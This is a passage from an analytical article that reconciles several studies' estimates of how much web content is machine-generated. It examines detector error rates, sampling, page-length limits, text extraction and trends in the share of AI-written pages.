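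| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | The English-only pages among these | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Generated or edited | Both error rates | 32.8% (32.2–33.4%) |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | January to July 2026 | English sites with 15 pages of prose | Binoculars | Most of the site's prose | None | 20.9% |

### Half of new articles

Graphite's May 2026 study sampled 55,400 pages at random from Common Crawl. Each page was in English, had at least 100 words, was marked up as an article, and gave a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite's own classifier also labelled each page as an article or a list-style article. About 15,700 of the pages date from before ChatGPT's release, leaving roughly 3,000 for each quarter since.

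Graphite calls an article machine-generated if a detector attributes most of it to a model. With Pangram, the AI-generated and AI-assisted parts together must outweigh the human part. Copyleaks has no assisted category, so the AI part alone must outweigh the human part. GPTZero gives one verdict for the whole article, and Graphite counts both "AI" and "mixed" as machine-generated. Graphite then averages the three detectors' shares of machine-generated articles for each quarter.

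| Period | Machine-generated share of new articles |
|---|---|
| One year after ChatGPT's release | 35.9% |
| Two years after | 48% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 49.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 50.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

With 3,000 articles a quarter, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so these numbers are too imprecise to show whether machine-written articles ever outnumbered human ones. The headlines were more definite. Graphite titled its October 2025 study *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, and Axios titled its 2026 report on the successor study *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

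Graphite's first study used 43,000 articles and a single detector, Surfer. It put the crossover in November 2024 and the start of the plateau in May 2024. The estimates in the second study are 3.3 points lower on average, which Graphite attributes to averaging three detectors. Part of the drop comes from Surfer's higher false positive rate, which was 4.2%, compared with an average of 1.7% for the other three. That difference adds about 2.5 points to the flagged share when all articles are human-written and 1.3 points when half are.

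Visokay and colleagues say in their table of earlier studies that Graphite corrected for false positives, but this appears to be a mistake. Graphite measures the false positive rates, but the calculation it describes only averages the shares of the quarter's articles that the three detectors flagged, without subtracting anything. The missing correction hardly affects a share so close to 50%.

### Whole sites, and pages with any machine text

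The 20.9% found by He, Govindan and colleagues covers sites whose earliest sampled capture dates from January to July 2026, so it is roughly a share of new sites. Among all 117,069 sites they classified, which date from 2020 onwards, the share was 7.3%. They ran Binoculars on 15 pages from each site and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. In tests, the classifier labelled about 0.1% of human-written sites as machine-written and missed about 2% of machine-written ones.

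Those tests used text from older models. In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder, and the method then detected none of the 67 sites the researchers made with the new version. It also detected none of the small sets of test sites they generated with GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 660 Wix pages they tested, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Their series rises from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then falls, and they suspect the fall occurs because Binoculars misses text from newer models.

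The highest published figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reports that Ahrefs' own detector found AI-generated content in 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025. Gandon (2026), in a message to a web-standards mailing list, reports that 2.5% of these pages were purely AI, 71.7% were mixed and 25.8% were purely human. The machine-generated share is therefore 2.5% or 74.2%, depending on whether mixed pages are counted.

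Graphite's detectors rarely found mixed text. GPTZero labelled 6.4% of the articles "mixed", and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Articles differ from other new pages, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large, so "mixed" must mean different things for different detectors. One possible reason for the gap is that small errors add up when a single flagged passage makes a page "mixed". A detector that wrongly flags 5% of passages, independently of one another, will flag at least one passage on about 40% of human-written pages with ten passages.

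### What each choice is worth

Restricting the count to recent pages has the largest effect. It raises Bestvater and colleagues' estimate from 10% to 35% within one crawl, although part of the increase arises because pages with a date are more likely to be articles.

Bestvater and colleagues' 35% is lower than Graphite's 50% mostly because the two figures cover different periods. Graphite's figure covers one recent quarter, while the 35% covers everything dated since ChatGPT's release, including the early months when machine text was rare. If Graphite's share rose evenly to 35.9% in the first year and to 48% in the second, then stayed at 50% until July 2026, the average over the whole period would be about 39%. This assumes that the crawl holds the same number of articles from each month. The gap between the two studies would then be four points instead of fifteen.

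Different dates can't explain the gap between Dolezal and colleagues' 35% and Graphite's share of close to 50%, because both describe the first half of 2025. Dolezal and colleagues include every kind of page with a long enough paragraph, while Graphite counts only articles, which probably contain more machine text than other pages. But the whole gap could also come from pages that were archived long after they were published. If 30% of the pages first archived in those months were older than ChatGPT, and half of the others were machine-written, the measured share would be 35%. The published data don't show how much each cause contributes.

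Dolezal and colleagues' limit of one page per host has the opposite effect, raising their estimate because it counts every host equally. Visokay and colleagues' least central group contains 90% of domains and has a machine-written share of 27.5%, while the shares in the other groups lie between 11.6% and 27.5%. Counting every domain equally would give an overall share of 26% to 27.5% instead of 23.6%, assuming that large and small domains within a group have similar shares. The same proportional change would account for three to five points of Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, so removing the limit would widen the gap with Graphite's estimate.

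Counting assisted text has little effect on Graphite's estimate. If Graphite treated the articles GPTZero labels "mixed" as human-written, its three-detector average for articles published since ChatGPT's release would fall by at most three points. The effect on Dolezal and colleagues' estimate is unknown, because they plot wholly generated text as a separate curve but give a number only for wholly generated and assisted text combined.

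### 10% and 32.8% from the same archive

The hardest gap to explain is between two estimates for English pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 10% of pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% in August. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, used Open Pangram and counted AI-edited pages as well as AI-generated ones.

Misses alone can't explain it. If the true share was 32.8% and the false positive rate was 1%, the sensitivity *s* of Bestvater and colleagues' detector would have to satisfy

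$$0.10 = 0.328\,s + 0.672 \times 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad s \approx 0.28$$

The lowest sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on an English test collection was 0.66.

Visokay and colleagues' statistical correction did not create the gap either, because the raw flagged shares must already have differed by a factor of about three. In their fitted model, Open Pangram detects about 93% of machine text on recent English pages. With a false positive rate between 2% and 4.5%, it would flag 32% to 34% of English-only pages, almost the same as the corrected share.

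The biggest cause is probably the minimum page length. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removes about 42% of captures. Bestvater and colleagues describe no minimum, so their 10,000 pages presumably include login screens, image galleries and near-empty listings, which a detector would rarely flag. Two smaller causes are that the August crawl is a month later and that Bestvater and colleagues' "English-language" pages may include some that combine English with another language. The table adjusts for these differences in turn, assuming that 58% of English pages are long enough and that the detector never flags the others.

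| Adjustment to Visokay and colleagues' estimate | Share |
|---|---|
| English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Moved back one month, at their rate of growth | 31.9% |
| Short pages added to the total | 18.5% |
| Bilingual pages counted as English | 15.5% |
| Bestvater and colleagues' result | 10% |

Visokay and colleagues do a similar calculation. They say that on all English captures, without text extraction, the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19%. The 10% is below this range, not within it as they claim, so three to nine points are still unexplained. For misses to account for the gap left in the table, Open Pangram would have to catch only 50% to 60% of the machine text in Bestvater and colleagues' sample. That is low for this detector but no longer absurd.

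The way each team extracted the text could lower the sensitivity that far. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the body text of a page, including menus, cookie notices and footers. Visokay and colleagues first isolated the main text with the program trafilatura. If a page has a 300-word machine-written article and 400 words of menus and links, the detector in the first study receives more menu and link text than article text. Dolezal and colleagues found that wrapping machine text in HTML made no difference to Pangram v3, but they tested a different detector, and markup around an article isn't the same as several hundred words of menus.

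The two teams set their thresholds in different ways, so the thresholds probably differ too. A lower threshold in Visokay and colleagues' study would help explain its higher false positive rate. But moving a threshold usually changes the number of false positives by a larger factor than the number of correct flags, because most machine text scores well above the threshold.

If every page Bestvater and colleagues flagged had enough text, they flagged about 17% of such pages in 2026 and 1.7% before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' rates are about twice as high in both periods. Menus that dilute human and machine text alike would explain this similar ratio more naturally than a different threshold would. The evidence is only indirect, and both causes may contribute.

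Weighting can't be the cause of the gap, because a simple random sample already has the crawl's mix of pages, and Visokay and colleagues weight their sample to match that mix. The gap also appears within every type of domain. The first column below covers English pages from all the 2026 crawls, and the second covers all languages in August.

| Domains | Flagged by Bestvater and colleagues | Estimated by Visokay and colleagues |
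|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Page length and menus could plausibly explain the threefold gap on .com and .org domains, but not the sixfold or sevenfold gap on .edu and .gov domains. Subtracting false positives from the first column would make the .edu and .gov gap even larger, since Open Pangram already flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages before ChatGPT. This gap may arise because all types of page share one curve over time in Visokay and colleagues' model, so the steep recent rise on .com pages could have pulled up the estimates for the much rarer institutional pages.

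The two overall figures also imply very different shares of recent pages on the web. If 39% of English pages published since ChatGPT's release contain machine text, as Graphite's series suggests for articles, then a share of 32.8% among all standing pages means that about 84% of English pages with enough text are newer than ChatGPT. A share of 10% means that only about 26% of all English pages are. The 84% seems high but possible, because pages disappear quickly, site owners rewrite old ones, and nearly a quarter of the addresses in the June 2026 crawl were new to the crawler. Bestvater and colleagues could help clarify this by publishing the proportion of their dated pages that are newer than ChatGPT.

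A direct test would take little effort. Somebody could use Open Pangram to score both the full body text and the extracted main text of the same 10,000 English pages, then apply both thresholds to each set of scores. The four resulting shares would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of text and how much from the threshold.

### How independent are the two figures of 35%?

Dolezal and colleagues took monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025. They found almost no machine text before ChatGPT and "as much as" 35% in a given month by the first half of 2025. Their 35% is therefore a monthly peak, whereas Bestvater and colleagues' 35% is an average over several years.

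The two teams used different archives, sampling methods and ways of dating pages, so their agreement is some evidence for their estimates. But both detectors come from Pangram Labs and may miss the same pages. Visokay and colleagues found that about 10% of the machine-written texts in the RAID collection were missed by both Open Pangram and Pangram 4. If the same were true in these two studies, the shared misses would lower both estimates from a true 39% to 35%, and comparing the studies would not reveal the error.

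The two figures also match partly by luck, because they cover different periods and their dating errors are probably in opposite directions. Graphite's results are a better check on the detector, because Copyleaks and GPTZero come from other companies and show a trend similar to Pangram's.

The exact share doesn't matter for measuring correlations if the detector's error rates are constant, because constant errors only stretch or shift the whole series. Dolezal and colleagues compared the monthly share with six properties of the text. As the share rose, pages became more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The share had no significant correlation with factual errors, links to other sites, compressibility or style. Any two things that both rise over three years will be correlated, so these correlations are weak evidence that machine text caused either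 change.

### A plateau and an acceleration

Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, but Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages has been rising faster since then. Among English-only pages, that share rose by 6.7 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 10.8 points a year between January 2025 and August 2026.

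A flat share of new pages can push up the standing share for years, but it shouldn't make it accelerate. Suppose that new pages make up a fraction *r* of the crawl each year and that the other pages keep their old mix. If *N* is the machine-written share of the new pages and *S* is the standing share, then

$$\text{annual rise in } S = r\,(N - S)$$

The rise slows as *S* gets closer to *N*. The next table uses Graphite's articles to stand for all new English pages and sets *r* at 0.27 so that the formula matches the first period.

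| Period | *N* | Average *S* | Predicted annual rise | Estimated annual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2025 | About 34% | About 9% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |
| January 2025 to August 2026 | About 50% | About 24% | About 7 points | 10.8 points |

With a plateau at 50%, the standing share should have kept rising at about the same speed. To get 10.8 points, *N* would have to be about 64%, or *r* would have to rise to about 0.42.

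Both trends can still be true if machine text has levelled off in articles but kept spreading on other new pages, such as product descriptions and small-business pages. He, Govindan and colleagues found many service businesses among their machine-written sites, including plumbers, restoration firms and clinics. Their data also support a rise in *r*. Among established sites in Bing's results, those that had switched to machine text had a median of 2.3 times as many newly captured addresses after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. Faster publishing by the sites that switched would add machine text to the crawl more quickly, but it would also raise the machine-written share of new pages unless people were publishing more too.

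Detector error could have produced either trend. Graphite may have found a plateau because its detectors missed a rise in machine text, as probably happened in the study of whole sites after mid-2025. That is less likely for Graphite, whose three detectors caught at least 95% of the unedited articles it generated with early-2026 models. But Graphite didn't test drafts that people had edited, so the real share could still be rising if editing has become more common. The acceleration that Visokay and colleagues report depends on their assumption that Open Pangram's false positive rate changed only once, after 2021.

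Bestvater and colleagues' data support the acceleration. On .com domains, their flagged share rose by 1.7 points between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and by 3.9 points from then to 2026. They used the same detector as Visokay and colleagues, so an increase in its false positives would affect both series. But the flagged share of .edu pages stayed at about 1% from early 2025 to 2026, which makes a general increase in false positives less likely. The acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain, and Graphite's plateau probably applies to articles and not to new pages in general.
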